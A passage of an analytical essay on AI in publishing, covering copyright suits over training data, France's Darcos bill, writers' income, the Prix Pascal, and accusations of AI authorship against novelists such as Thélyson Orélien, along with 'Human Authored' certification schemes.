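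Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, gave writers more hope. He ruled for Meta, but only because the thirteen authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that a company that uses books to build a tool for producing endless competing books will often be breaking the law. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which Chhabria considered a poor comparison because schoolchildren don't go on to flood the market with books. American law on this question remains unsettled.

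### The law in France, the European Union and Britain

Under a 2019 EU directive, companies may copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. An author who does nothing therefore counts as having agreed. Whether the exception covers training a commercial language model is still disputed. A Munich court held in November 2025 that it didn't protect OpenAI, whose model had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a novelist can't tell from a summary whether the data includes a particular novel.

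In March 2025 the French publishers' union, the writers' society SGDL (Société des gens de lettres) and a union of authors and composers sued Meta in Paris over its use of copyrighted books. According to Livres Hebdo's *Livres piratés* (2026), about ten independent publishers have since formed an association, Adepia, to sue AI companies, and expected to send the first formal notices before the end of 2026.

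They all have difficulty proving what a company copied. The American authors could demand Anthropic's internal files, but a French claimant has much weaker powers to do so. Laure Darcos, a French senator, has proposed a bill to make proof easier. If some sign in a system's development or output makes it plausible that the maker used a protected work, a civil court would presume that it did, and the maker would have to prove otherwise. A novelist might show, for instance, that a chatbot can continue her third chapter almost word for word.

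The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the National Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day, the deputies ran out of time before reaching the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). The presumption is therefore not yet law.

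Technology companies have fought the bill hard. The French AI company Mistral, whose models the Prix Pascal's organisers list among those entrants may use, opposes it, as does the industry body Afnum, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, argues that the bill would require companies to prove that they had not used a work, which it calls impossible, and would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. The first point has some force, because it is hard to show that trillions of words include no copy of a novel. But only the company knows what it downloaded, and it could keep a list. Industry representatives also warn that some models might become unavailable in France, though they name none, according to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026).

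If the bill passes, it would help writers prove that a company used a book, but they would still have to show that the use was illegal. It would not give them a general right to refuse.

British law allows this kind of copying only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed letting companies train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. The plan met furious opposition. Dancey-Downs recounts how the Don't Steal This Book campaign responded with a paperback containing 88 pages of authors' names followed by 86 blank pages, which represent what will be left if ministers legalise "book theft". In November 2026 she was still describing legalisation as a threat. But the existing law may protect authors less than it seems to, because most companies train their models abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its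 claim over training because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in Britain.

### Does this count against the prize or against all AI use?

The organisers don't mention training data in their manifesto or on their home page. This is a serious omission, given that they accept every large language model and ask entrants to document their methods carefully.

They can reply that the consent objection applies equally to a student who asks ChatGPT to explain Proust and to a publisher who uses it to draft a press release. It may also apply to the writers' own campaign. In April 2026 the SACD, which represents French playwrights and screenwriters, sent its members an open letter to sign in support of the presumption. *Defending authors with words that aren't their own*, by the filmmaker and blogger Labourdette (2026), argues that an AI obviously wrote the letter. He adds that the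 authors' society Scam then circulated the same text. Scam's call to its members is *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026). Labourdette's evidence is the letter's style, which proves little, but if he is right, people who think AI companies robbed them still used AI to make their case.

Entrants also add almost nothing to the harm. If 500 people each paid €20 a month for two months to write their books, the total would be €20,000, a negligible sum for any AI company. The companies would have copied the same books even if the Prix Pascal had never existed.

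Still, the prize is more open to this objection than the student is. A model can write a fluent chapter in French partly because its makers trained it on chapters by French novelists. The entrant then uses it to make a book that competes with theirs, whereas the student isn't competing with Proust. The organisers also go further than tolerating AI use, since they require it for entry and honour the result.

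The organisers could address this fairly easily. Entrants already name their model in the technical file, so the organisers could also ask what is publicly known about its training data and let the jury take that into account. They could give part of the prize money to a writers' fund. Or they could add a category for models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Pleias, a Paris company, has released such models, which would suit the organisers' pride in French AI. These models are tiny compared with ChatGPT or Claude, though, and would struggle to keep a plot consistent for 150 pages. But an author who produced a good book with one would have a strong case for meeting the manifesto's criterion of new methods.

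### What has happened to writers' income

Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 people who work in the industry, such as agents and editors, for her November 2025 study of AI and the British novel. Of the novelists, 39 per cent said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 per cent expected it to do so in future. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely.

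Only the first of those figures describes losses that have already happened, and it represents about 100 people. They reported the losses themselves, and it was their own judgment that AI was the cause. Novelists who are angry about AI were also probably more likely to fill in the questionnaire. The survey is good evidence that many novelists are frightened, but weaker evidence of how much money they have lost.

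Much of the damage to novelists so far may also have come from losing work other than novels. Many live on copywriting, translation and similar jobs, which a company can now hand to a chatbot. In a January 2024 survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, the main British writers' union, 36 per cent of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. A novelist who loses a copywriting client may have to give up her novel as well, even if she has lost no readers to AI books.

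In a 2024 speech, the president of the SGDL described French translators' fear that publishers would routinely run texts through a machine and leave translators only to check the output. He asked whether the trade might disappear, though he gave no figures in that passage. The job he dreaded looks uncomfortably like the one the Prix Pascal's organisers admire, in which the author directs, chooses and rejects. The main difference is that an entrant picks the project and can throw the whole draft away, while a translator gets the machine's draft from a client, along with a lower fee.

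Writers were getting poorer long before ChatGPT. The British authors' licensing body ALCS found that the median professional author earned £12,330 from writing in 2006 and £7,000 in its 2022 survey, which it carried out before ChatGPT's release. In France, the literary festivals' network Relief asserted in its *Lettre ouverte politique du livre* (2025) that most authors were becoming poorer while success was concentrating on a few books, and didn't mention AI in that passage. In June 2026, the SGDL's president, Christophe Hardy, spoke of "all sorts of alarming signals" for authors in the speech that opens the SGDL's *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026). AI's own effect on authors is hard to isolate because the problem is older than AI's arrival in publishing.

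Amazon should be the place to look for direct competition, since Dancey-Downs describes it as full of AI-generated romances, self-help titles and novelty books. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, examined 558 books on herbal remedies that appeared on Amazon in the first nine months of 2025 and judged that AI had probably written 82 per cent of them. The company profits from alarm about AI writing, and herbal remedies are close to a worst case. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel studied the whole market and reported in early 2026 that the number of new books on Amazon had roughly tripled since language models spread, while their average quality had fallen.

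But these figures count titles, and a title can be listed on Amazon without selling a copy. Writers need to know how many sales the AI books take from them. Amazon could work that out better than anyone, because since 2023 it has required people who self-publish there to declare AI-generated text, but it has made little of that information public.

The harm would be easy to calculate in one part of Amazon's business. Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay a monthly fee to read as much as they like, and Amazon divides a fund among authors according to how many of their pages are read. If AI books took 5 per cent of the pages, and subscribers would otherwise have spent that time on human authors, those authors would lose 5 per cent of their income from the fund. This would happen even if each AI book had few readers, provided there were enough of them. Writers of romance and crime series, many of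 whom depend on the scheme, have more to fear from AI books than a literary novelist with a Paris publisher.

The Prix Pascal by itself can hardly affect anyone's income. It will help one book a year get published, and any prize money its founders offer would not otherwise have gone to a human novelist. Its opponents therefore need to argue that it will change how other people behave.

### The signal and the timing

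Dancey-Downs argues this, and so does Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026), which called the prize's timing "problematic, to say the least" on 22 October, two days after the competition opened. That month, Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him, and the Society of Authors backed an ethical AI charter, then withdrew its support after its members revolted. Earlier in October, the journalist Vauhini Vara had claimed in *The Atlantic* that the winner of the Caine Prize, for African short stories, used AI. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026) responded that generative AI was harming literature for everyone, because readers were beginning to wonder whether every writer had used it.

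The founders had apparently been working on the prize since the summer, so they can't have designed it as a response to the scandal. But they may have chosen to launch it during the scandal. If they had originally planned to launch on 2 November, the date on the manifesto, they brought the launch forward by nearly two weeks while the scandal was in the news. Perhaps they only wanted to give entrants more time. A launch in January would have offended fewer people and given the jury time to read.

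The worry that publishers will take the prize as permission will outlast the complaint about its bad timing, which is a matter of manners and will be forgotten by the second edition. A publisher who sees a book co-written with AI win and sell well might commission ten more and sign fewer new novelists. So far, though, the French literary world has been moving the other way, as Claudel's plan for the Goncourt's rules suggests. The founders still seemed to be looking for a publisher at the end of October. If a large house buys the winning book and it sells, the worry will become much more serious.

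The prize could help or mislead readers. An openly co-written book doesn't mislead anyone, and giving ambitious AI users a respectable prize to enter might slightly reduce suspicion of other writers. But this depends on what the publisher prints on the cover. Most French readers would associate a red band reading "Prix Pascal" with philosophy, and would realize the book was written with AI only if the band gave the prize's full name, which includes "Littérature IA".

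The signal may be hardest on the winner. Dancey-Downs compares an accusation of AI use to a scarlet letter, which authors can't easily remove whether or not they are guilty. A Prix Pascal winner will have voluntarily disclosed using AI. If they later write a novel without it and send it to a publisher, the editor may well not believe them.

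## Publishers and juries that drop authors suspected of using AI

An editor can't see how an author wrote a novel. She reads the manuscript, perhaps asks about earlier drafts, and takes the author's word for the rest. Once the publisher prints the author's name on the cover, booksellers and juries rely on that word too, as do the hundreds of thousands of readers a big prize can bring. Most publishers would probably agree with the title of RTL's *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur* (2026), which translates as "Everything rests on trust with the author".

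Publishers who drop authors over AI base their case on this dependence. An author who hides AI use leads the publisher to vouch for something false, however good the book is. The publisher might have accepted the manuscript if the author had been open about it, but it never got the chance to decide. Random House dealt with a similar deception in 2006, when the American writer James Frey admitted that he had invented parts of his memoir *A Million Little Pieces*. It offered refunds to people who had bought the book, although the quality of the writing had not changed.

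The argument also has a legal form. In most publishing contracts, authors guarantee that the work is original, and French law obliges them to guarantee the publisher undisturbed use of the rights they sell. A large contribution from a model may put these guarantees in doubt. But the contract argument applies to fewer cases than the trust argument. A novelist who asked a chatbot about bus routes in Colombia and then wrote every sentence herself has probably broken no ordinary guarantee, and she has broken trust only if she denied using AI when the publisher asked.

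Fairness to the other candidates gives juries another reason to be strict. A novel written mostly by AI takes a place on the list from one that someone spent four years writing.

The Académie Goncourt hasn't always been so concerned about who wrote a book. No writer may win its prize twice, but Romain Gary, who won in 1956, won again in 1975 with *La Vie devant soi*, published under the name Émile Ajar. A younger relative played Ajar in public. When "Ajar" tried to turn the prize down, the academy's president replied that it had voted for a book and not for a candidate. Gary's authorship became public after his death, and the novel still counts as the 1975 winner. Gary did write the book himself, though, and deceived the jury only about which person had written it.

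### The accusation against Thélyson Orélien

Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), follows a schoolteacher who flees gang rule in Haiti and crosses twelve countries to reach Canada. It began as an unsolicited manuscript. Les Éditions du Boréal published it in Quebec and Grasset in France, and foreign publishers bought translation rights in more than twenty countries, according to Snaije's *In France, the Publishing Industry Endures an Autumn of Discontent* (2026). The novel won the Prix du roman Fnac on 21 September 2026 and was also in the running for the Goncourt, the Renaudot, the Femina and the Médicis.

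At 4:39 that afternoon, an anonymous X account with 92 followers claimed that AI had written almost all of the novel. The account was called Balance ton Claude, after Anthropic's model and *Balance ton porc* ("expose your pig"), the French counterpart of #MeToo. It posted screenshots as evidence from Pangram, the AI detector that the Académie Goncourt later used on its other candidates.

The account had run several passages through Pangram, including the first two chapters, and reported a result of "100% AI" for almost all of them. It counted more than twenty flagged passages. To show how unlikely a mistake was, it raised a false positive rate of 0.0041 per cent, which it attributed to Pangram, to the power of twenty. The result is a decimal with 87 zeros after the point, which would make an error practically impossible.

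Casaux pointed out the next day, in *IA ou pas ?* (2026), that this calculation is wrong. Multiplying the rates works only if the tests are independent, and these were twenty passages from one book by one author. A feature of Orélien's style that causes a false positive in one passage may well cause one in all twenty. In the worst case, the twenty results are no stronger evidence than a single result, so the chance of error is about 1 in 24,000. Pangram's own overall estimate is 1 in 10,000, and the rate can vary with the language of the text, according to de Vignemont's *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (2026). Either figure would still make the accusation serious, if it holds for literary French by a Haitian writer. Casaux found the evidence interesting but the certainty unjustified, which seems fair given what anyone knew that week.

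Journalists ran their own tests. One test in Canada attributed 94 per cent of a text to AI and others gave results above 90 per cent, according to Yaktu's *Thélyson Orélien nie avoir utilisé une IA pour écrire son roman* (2026), a French news digest. But 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported that detectors clearly contradicted one another. The creator of the detector Pangram had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but conceded that statistical analysis always leaves some uncertainty.

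Samuel Fitoussi, a 29-year-old conservative columnist whose books include *Woke Fiction*, was behind the account. He repeatedly denied it to AFP. On 25 September he came forward in *Le Figaro*, the newspaper he writes for, and said he had worked with four other people.

De Vignemont argues that the accusers wanted to bring down a Black immigrant whose novel about migration the literary establishment was about to honor. The book had begun to have political effects. Robert Ménard, the mayor of Béziers, whose critics often place him on the far right, said it had made him rethink his view of migrants. Fitoussi's politics may explain why he tested this book, but they aren't evidence of whether Orélien used AI. Accusers who choose their targets for political reasons would produce an unfair list of disgraced authors even with a perfect detector.

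According to Chauvin's *Rentrée littéraire 2026* (2026), Orélien denounced a racist campaign and said he had never used AI to produce texts. Both publishers stood by him. Two booksellers at Payot in Lausanne, who had found the novel deeply moving, kept recommending it after a customer made a scene, according to Blick's *Payot Lausanne vend toujours le livre de Thélyson Orélien* (2026).

His position weakened when journalists found that texts he had published earlier in Canada resembled other people's books and news reports, and that some paragraphs were almost identical. On 13 October he apologised for what he called unacceptable mistakes of his youth.

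### The Goncourt's decision

The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list of sixteen on 25 September, four days after the post on X. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), the academy said the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of an AI, and that it wanted to protect the integrity of the prize. AFP's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reported plagiarism as a second ground. The plagiarism Orélien has admitted is in other texts, so it makes his word less reliable but isn't evidence that a model wrote this novel.

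Philippe Claudel, the academy's president, defended the decision a month later in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that everything pointed to the same conclusion whichever detector was used. This is hard to reconcile with the conflicting results that newsrooms had reported in September. Perhaps the academy used better tools or longer extracts than the newsrooms.

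A jury can drop a book on less proof than a court would need, because nobody has a right to a place on the Goncourt list. The academy was going to halve the list to eight titles on 6 October, so it could have waited eleven days and left Orélien out without explanation. When it announced its reason, it told the public that the book was probably written by AI, and that claim should rest on better evidence than a decision to prefer other novels. Claudel might reply that everyone would have guessed the reason for a silent omission, and that the other candidates deserved a quick answer.

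Most other prize juries also dropped the book, but readers kept buying it at first. By the end of September it topped the French sales chart, ahead of the novelist Marc Levy, according to Chauvin's *Ce roman controversé exclu de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026). Some buyers were probably curious about the controversy. By then Orélien had cut short his tour of France and gone home to Quebec, and his website had stopped working, as Le Nouvelliste reported in *Thélyson Orélien, l'étoile fuyante* (2026).

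### What Boréal found

Boréal suspended its promotion of the book in September, citing concern for Orélien's well-being. Boréal and Orélien said at first that they were assembling a detailed record to prove he had written the book without AI. A few weeks later, Boréal announced that Orélien had decided to end the process, according to The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026). Ndongo, in *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, says instead that Orélien had failed to provide tangible proof. Both accounts could be true, but the first makes Orélien look worse because it suggests he gave up rather than searched for proof and found none.

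In his statement of 13 October, Orélien said AI had created "no sentence" of the novel, according to France-Guyane's *Thélyson Orélien dément avoir utilisé l'IA mais reconnaît des plagiats* (2026). He said he had started the book in 2017 and finished a first draft in 2019. Around the same time, Boréal said it would keep the book on sale.

On 21 October, Boréal announced that it would not reprint Orélien's novel or publish anything else by him. It had gathered all the working versions of the manuscript and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI markers (*balises d'IA*) in the metadata of certain documents. Metadata is information stored in a file about the file itself, such as its creation date and the program used to create it. Boréal had been due to print more copies that week, which may be why it felt it had to decide.

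Boréal said it still didn't know to what extent Orélien had used AI and would probably never have a definitive answer. The French phrase, *dans quelle mesure*, refers to the amount, though Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026) translates it as "in what capacity".

The markers are better evidence than a detector's score because they come from the files themselves and don't depend on anyone's impression of the style, but they are ambiguous. Ndongo explains them as invisible watermarks that some models add to what they generate. Such a watermark is a pattern in the text or image, though, whereas Boréal spoke of metadata. A marker in a file's metadata might mean that Orélien had pasted in a chapter from a chatbot, run a correction tool over his own chapter, or kept a page of chatbot research among his notes. Legouge's *Cette fois, il ne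 s'agit plus d'un score* (2026) likewise calls the traces an important new element that doesn't yet show what the AI did.

The 2019 draft could settle much of this. No model available in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, could have written a coherent French novel. If a file that an expert can reliably date to 2019 contains most of the printed text, the accusation that AI wrote almost all of it is false. If the draft is completely different from the book, or doesn't exist, Orélien has a lot to explain. Boréal collected the working versions, so its analyst may already have made this comparison. Publishing the result, even in summary, would be far more useful than only mentioning "markers".

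According to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal said that new elements, "confirmed" in recent days, "indicate" that Orélien used AI in the writing process. Boréal had therefore confirmed the elements, presumably the markers, and inferred from them that he used AI. This conclusion is stronger than a suspicion but much weaker than the original claim that a machine wrote nearly everything. News organisations turned Boréal's careful wording into claims of very different strength. Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) had the publisher admitting that "AI was indeed used" to write the novel. Reuters reported that Boréal "found" he had used AI to write it, and The Canadian Press reported that Boréal said it had found evidence.

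### Did he break trust?

Boréal complained that Orélien had given it a false assurance. The publisher said it had kept trusting him after the allegations because he told it that he had never used AI tools. On the day Boréal broke with him, Orélien acknowledged using AI for research, according to Bossa's *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (2026). If his assurance was as broad as Boréal says, this admission is enough to show that he misled the publisher, whatever the metadata means.

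He might answer that he had only ever denied using AI to write. His public denial in September was about producing texts and didn't rule out using AI for research. According to La Télé, Boréal understood him to have denied using AI "for the creation of his novel", and reasonable people could disagree about whether research is part of creation. He and Boréal may therefore have had different ideas of what he had promised.

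This makes Boréal's position easier to defend than the Goncourt's. A publisher can drop an author for giving it a false assurance under pressure, without deciding who wrote the sentences. Boréal also stood by its literary judgement, saying it had chosen the book because it was deeply moving. But most people who read the headlines would have concluded that Boréal had confirmed what the account on X said, and Boréal must have known this. Giving a false answer about research is a much less serious offence than putting one's name to a novel written by a machine, but Orélien is suffering the consequences of the more serious one.

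Most of Orélien's foreign deals appear to have collapsed. Snaije still described Grasset as the book's French publisher on 11 November, and Grasset doesn't appear to have publicly broken with him, as Boréal did. Fnac doesn't appear to have withdrawn its prize either. Their silence is awkward because both vouched for the same book as Boréal. Orélien seems to have added nothing substantial to his denial since October.

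### The inquiry that cleared Jamir Nazir

The Commonwealth Foundation handled a similar accusation differently. It runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for unpublished stories by citizens of Commonwealth countries. Judges pick a winner from each of five regions and then an overall winner. The British literary magazine *Granta* had been publishing the regional winners. In 2026, Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean prize with "The Serpent in the Grove".

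Readers picked out sentences that they found suspiciously strange. Dancey-Downs quotes one of them: "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men." A language model can certainly produce a metaphor like this, with the right rhythm and no clear meaning. But a writer might also risk an odd image to describe how men appear on every bench when a certain woman walks past, so the sentence is poor evidence on its own. Pangram had also flagged the story, along with two other winners.

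The foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, and then named him the overall winner. Choosing him was a much stronger statement than clearing him quietly and giving the main prize to somebody else, because the foundation staked its own reputation on his honesty. Outsiders could assess the clearance more easily if they knew what Nazir had shown the investigators. Handwritten notes or dated drafts would be convincing, but a signed denial would be little better as evidence than Orélien's.

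*Granta* instead decided to stop entering publishing partnerships over which it has no editorial control. This follows from the trust argument, since the magazine had put its name to stories that other people chose. But the change may not achieve much, because Boréal and Grasset both had full editorial control over Orélien's novel and still could not say how he had written it.

The main difference between the two institutions was that the foundation investigated before it decided. The Académie Goncourt decided within four days, and the only known investigation of Orélien's files came from his publisher nearly a month later. A short story is also much easier to investigate than a novel, because its author can explain every sentence in an afternoon.

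### Hachette and *Shy Girl*

Hachette, one of the world's largest publishing groups, had already dropped Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026. Ballard had self-published the book in 2025, and Hachette then brought out a British edition and planned an American one. Readers on Goodreads, Reddit and YouTube complained that the prose sounded like a chatbot's, and a detector rated much of it as AI-generated. After *The New York Times* asked about the evidence, Hachette withdrew the British edition and cancelled the American one.

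Ballard denied using AI herself and said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. She therefore concedes that AI may have been used on her text, which neither Nazir nor Orélien has conceded about his own, but her account also makes her a victim of the deception. A strict defender of the trust argument would say that an author is responsible for everything published under her name, including an editor's changes. That seems right as a rule for contracts, but it is harsh as a judgement of her honesty if her account is true.

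Hachette's editors had bought a novel that was already on sale, so they could read both the text and the public's comments before signing, but they acted only when a newspaper contacted them. Grasset also belongs to the Hachette group, so one part of the company dropped an author over suspected AI use in March and another supported one in September. The group's houses make their own editorial decisions, but an author who signs with any of them would have trouble predicting how it will respond to an accusation.

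### The same rule for Philippe Jaenada?

Jaenada won the Goncourt on 3 November with *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel* and kept the prize after admitting to using half a sentence from ChatGPT (Snaije says a whole sentence). Snaije reports that the muted response raised questions about a racial double standard, since Jaenada is white and accusations of AI use so far seem to have fallen disproportionately on authors of colour.

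The difference in scale explains part of this. The academy thought that a machine had written most of Orélien's book, whereas Jaenada's contained only half a sentence by AI. Jaenada also volunteered the information and said that he was playing with the reader. A jury can consistently accept a small, playful use of AI and reject a book written mostly by a machine.

But the strict version of the trust argument doesn't allow this distinction. If hidden AI use breaks trust however good the book is, it presumably does so however short the passage is, and Jaenada told the public only after he had won. The academy was apparently willing to overlook small amounts before then. According to de Vignemont, Claudel said that the fifteen other novels on the first list had easily passed the Pangram test apart from "a few ridiculous dregs", and he didn't name the books concerned. The academy seems to have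 applied the rule that a novel must not be largely the work of a machine. That is a sensible rule, but the academy would have to say where "largely" begins, and an author below that threshold would have done nothing wrong.

The double standard is more worrying before any jury decides. Somebody tested Orélien's book on the day he won and published the result, while the fifteen other candidates were tested afterwards, in private, by a body that did not want to embarrass them.

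| Author | Accusation | Evidence | Author's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thélyson Orélien | AI wrote almost all of the novel | Pangram scores, conflicting results from other detectors, AI markers in the metadata of some files | AI for research only; admits plagiarism in earlier texts | Off the Goncourt list; Boréal breaks with him |
| Jamir Nazir | AI wrote the story | Odd sentences, a Pangram score | Cleared after an investigation | Overall winner; *Granta* changes its policy on partnerships |
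| Mia Ballard | AI wrote much of the novel | Readers' complaints, a detector's score | Says a hired editor used AI | Hachette withdraws one edition and cancels another |
| Philippe Jaenada | None before he spoke | His own admission | Half a sentence, to play with the reader | Keeps the Goncourt |

Jaenada's is the only case in which the printed book certainly contains AI-generated words, yet he suffered the least. This makes more sense than it seems to, because he admitted to so little. Still, an author in Orélien's position might reasonably conclude that the safest course is to confess cheerfully to a little AI use, whether or not the confession is complete.

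### The mark an accusation leaves

One objection to all of these decisions is that even a false accusation damages an author. Dancey-Downs makes this point with her image of the scarlet letter, and Nazir is the best example. An official investigation cleared him and he won the top prize, but articles about AI in literature still mention his story alongside the scandals. Most people who saw the accusation probably never saw the result of the inquiry.

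An older case in French literature is that of Yambo Ouologuem, a Malian writer who won the Prix Renaudot in 1968 for *Le Devoir de violence* and was then accused of plagiarism. According to Snaije, most academics now place his borrowings in a grey zone of deliberate reference to other books. Penguin Classics has reissued the novel in English. The rehabilitation came too late to help him much, as he had returned to Mali, withdrawn from literary life and published very little more. He died in 2017.

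Anyone can check an accusation of plagiarism by comparing the texts, but an innocent author accused of using AI has to prove that they didn't use it. Drafts are the obvious proof, but many writers overwrite the same file every day, lose an old laptop or throw their notebooks away. Such a writer could cooperate fully and still have nothing to show, which to outsiders would look much like Orélien's unfinished record.

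Publishers can answer that the accusations come from others. Boréal kept the book on sale for a month during the row and acted only after an outside analysis had found evidence other than a detector's score. It also had obligations to the booksellers and readers who had relied on its word, and to its other authors, whose books would come under suspicion if it seemed not to care. Though incomplete, this is a good answer, because a publisher that did nothing would be telling honest novelists that their honesty made no difference.

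A publisher that drops an author on suspicion may be wrong. Suppose it drops ten authors and is 90 per cent sure that each one used AI without saying so. On average, one will be innocent and will have lost a publisher, foreign contracts and probably any hope of another deal. If the publisher keeps all ten, nine will go on collecting royalties and praise for work they misrepresented. Many people would accept nine undeserved royalty cheques to avoid ruining one honest writer. Publishers can also take milder measures during an investigation, such as pausing a reprint or adding a note to later editions.

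Boréal's position on investigations is harder to accept. It said that it would not investigate its authors, "now or in the future", and had made an exception only because the situation was extraordinary. That is understandable, since novelists don't want an editor who might one day search their files. But the Commonwealth Foundation was able to clear Nazir only because it was willing to investigate. A publisher could make investigations less hostile by agreeing with the author, before signing, on which uses of AI are acceptable and which drafts to keep. Orélien and Boréal could then have argued about the agreed terms and the saved drafts instead of what he had meant by "never". Without such an agreement, the investigating is left to outsiders who have access to Pangram and their own reasons for checking a book.

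## Labels, charters and entry rules that allow some AI use

Writers' organisations in three countries now run schemes that might have prevented the dispute over what Orélien had promised Boréal. They decide which uses of AI are acceptable, including some questions to a chatbot, and have authors declare that they went no further. Unlike the founders of the Prix Pascal, they don't celebrate AI writing. AFP's October report in The Straits Times raised the question of when AI-assisted research becomes AI writing, and the organisations that have tried to answer it disagree.

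### One name, three sets of rules

The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, introduced a certification mark called Human Authored in January 2025. The Society of Authors launched a British version at the London Book Fair in March 2026, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. To use the logo on a book, an author registers the title and signs a legal declaration about how they wrote it.

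The British scheme is open only to the society's members and covers only text. Members declare that they didn't produce the work with a generative model, but they may use one for "assistive purposes" such as spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming or research, according to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Dillon (2026) reported for the society in *Human Authored* that more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books by September. The society has more than 12,000 members, so a reader can't conclude anything from a missing logo.

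In *Human Authored*, Hemery (2026), one of the registered authors, describes AI as a personal assistant he could never have afforded. He uses it for searches and spreadsheets, and has asked it about an idea much as he might ask a colleague, but he would never rely on it to write original content.

The Writers' Union of Canada has a slightly more generous definition. Its *Human Authored Program* lets members use AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else that doesn't generate text. Only sole authors can register, and only with books published since 2020. The union won't advise on doubtful cases, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so authors have to judge their own.

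The American rules are more detailed and in places stricter. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows a model to write or change only a trifling ("de minimis") amount of text. It permits tools that correct single words but not tools that rewrite whole sentences. Authors may use AI for outlining and brainstorming only "at a very high level". Using it to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if none of the model's words appear in the book.

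A Canadian novelist could therefore let a model plan all thirty chapters of a novel, write them herself and use the "Human Authored" logo. The American mark has the same wording. Using it on such a book would violate the spirit of the mark, though perhaps not its definition, which concerns only the text.

All three organisations distinguish AI-assisted from AI-generated work mainly by whether AI wrote the sentences. This is practical because authors usually know whether they wrote a sentence, while few people can say exactly where an idea came from. But a book's ideas can matter more than its wording. In a detective novel, the solution to the murder may matter more than fifty pages of description, yet a British or Canadian author can apparently get the solution from a chatbot and keep the label. The Prix Pascal's organisers, who value conception above execution, would presumably disagree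 with these priorities.

These definitions give odd results for the two best-known French cases of the autumn. If AI helped Orélien only with research and wrote none of his sentences, as he maintains, his novel would meet the Canadian definition. Jaenada's Goncourt winner would fail it on a strict reading, because the Canadian union makes no exception for small amounts of generated text. In the United States, his half-sentence from ChatGPT would surely count as trivial.

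None of the three schemes is French. In June the Society of Authors presented its logo in Brussels to delegates from writers' organisations in 27 countries, hoping more of them would start national versions, according to Dillon. For now, a French novelist could use the American mark for an edition published in the United States, but a translation needs its own certification.

The labelling rules in the EU's AI Act, which have begun to apply, will do little to help French readers of fiction. The Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text only when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A novel from a publishing house would almost never be covered.

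### The charter that the Society of Authors left after a week

On 14 October 2026 the Society of Authors tried to extend the same approach from authors to companies with a charter that publishers, agents and prize bodies could sign. It had worked on the charter with the Authors Guild, the British Creators' Rights Alliance and writers' organisations in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier backed it, according to *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026). Chevalier called it a step towards transparency at a time when some authors have AI write their books and some publishers release AI books with no author.

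Organisations that sign the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* agree to train their staff, assess the risks of each use of AI, and publish a policy on where they use it. They must get consent before they train a model on a creator's work or use a model to make a new work from it. Where they can, they should choose models from developers who license their training data. They also promise to disclose AI-generated content that forms "a material part" of a published work, and they ask authors to tell them when AI has "materially" contributed to a manuscript. The charter does not define "material", although any dispute like Boréal's would depend on what that word means.

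Signatories also pledge to use AI "for good", for instance to widen access and help more creators find an audience (Albanese, 2026, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*). The society's list had seven signatories, of which four were writers' organisations and only one, Alma Books, was recognisably a book publisher. The Authors Guild helped create the charter but wasn't on the list.

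Many members were furious. The novelist KJ Charles, in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, complained that the writers' organisations had apparently signed in their members' names without consulting them. Charles also objected that a charter of ethical use concedes that ethical use is possible. Charles argued that publishers who hope to save money on copy editors already know they will put people out of work, and that the society was offering them an "ethical" badge without inspections or consequences.

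Charles is right that nobody would have checked, but the duty to publish a policy had some value. A novelist with two offers could have compared how each publisher used AI, and a publisher that broke its own policy would have been much easier to shame than one that had never published one. The worst mistake was the title. The society and its partners called the document a charter of ethical use, but wrote in it that "truly ethical" generative AI depends on first correcting problems such as the unpaid use of creative work. Writers were likely to notice the contradiction.

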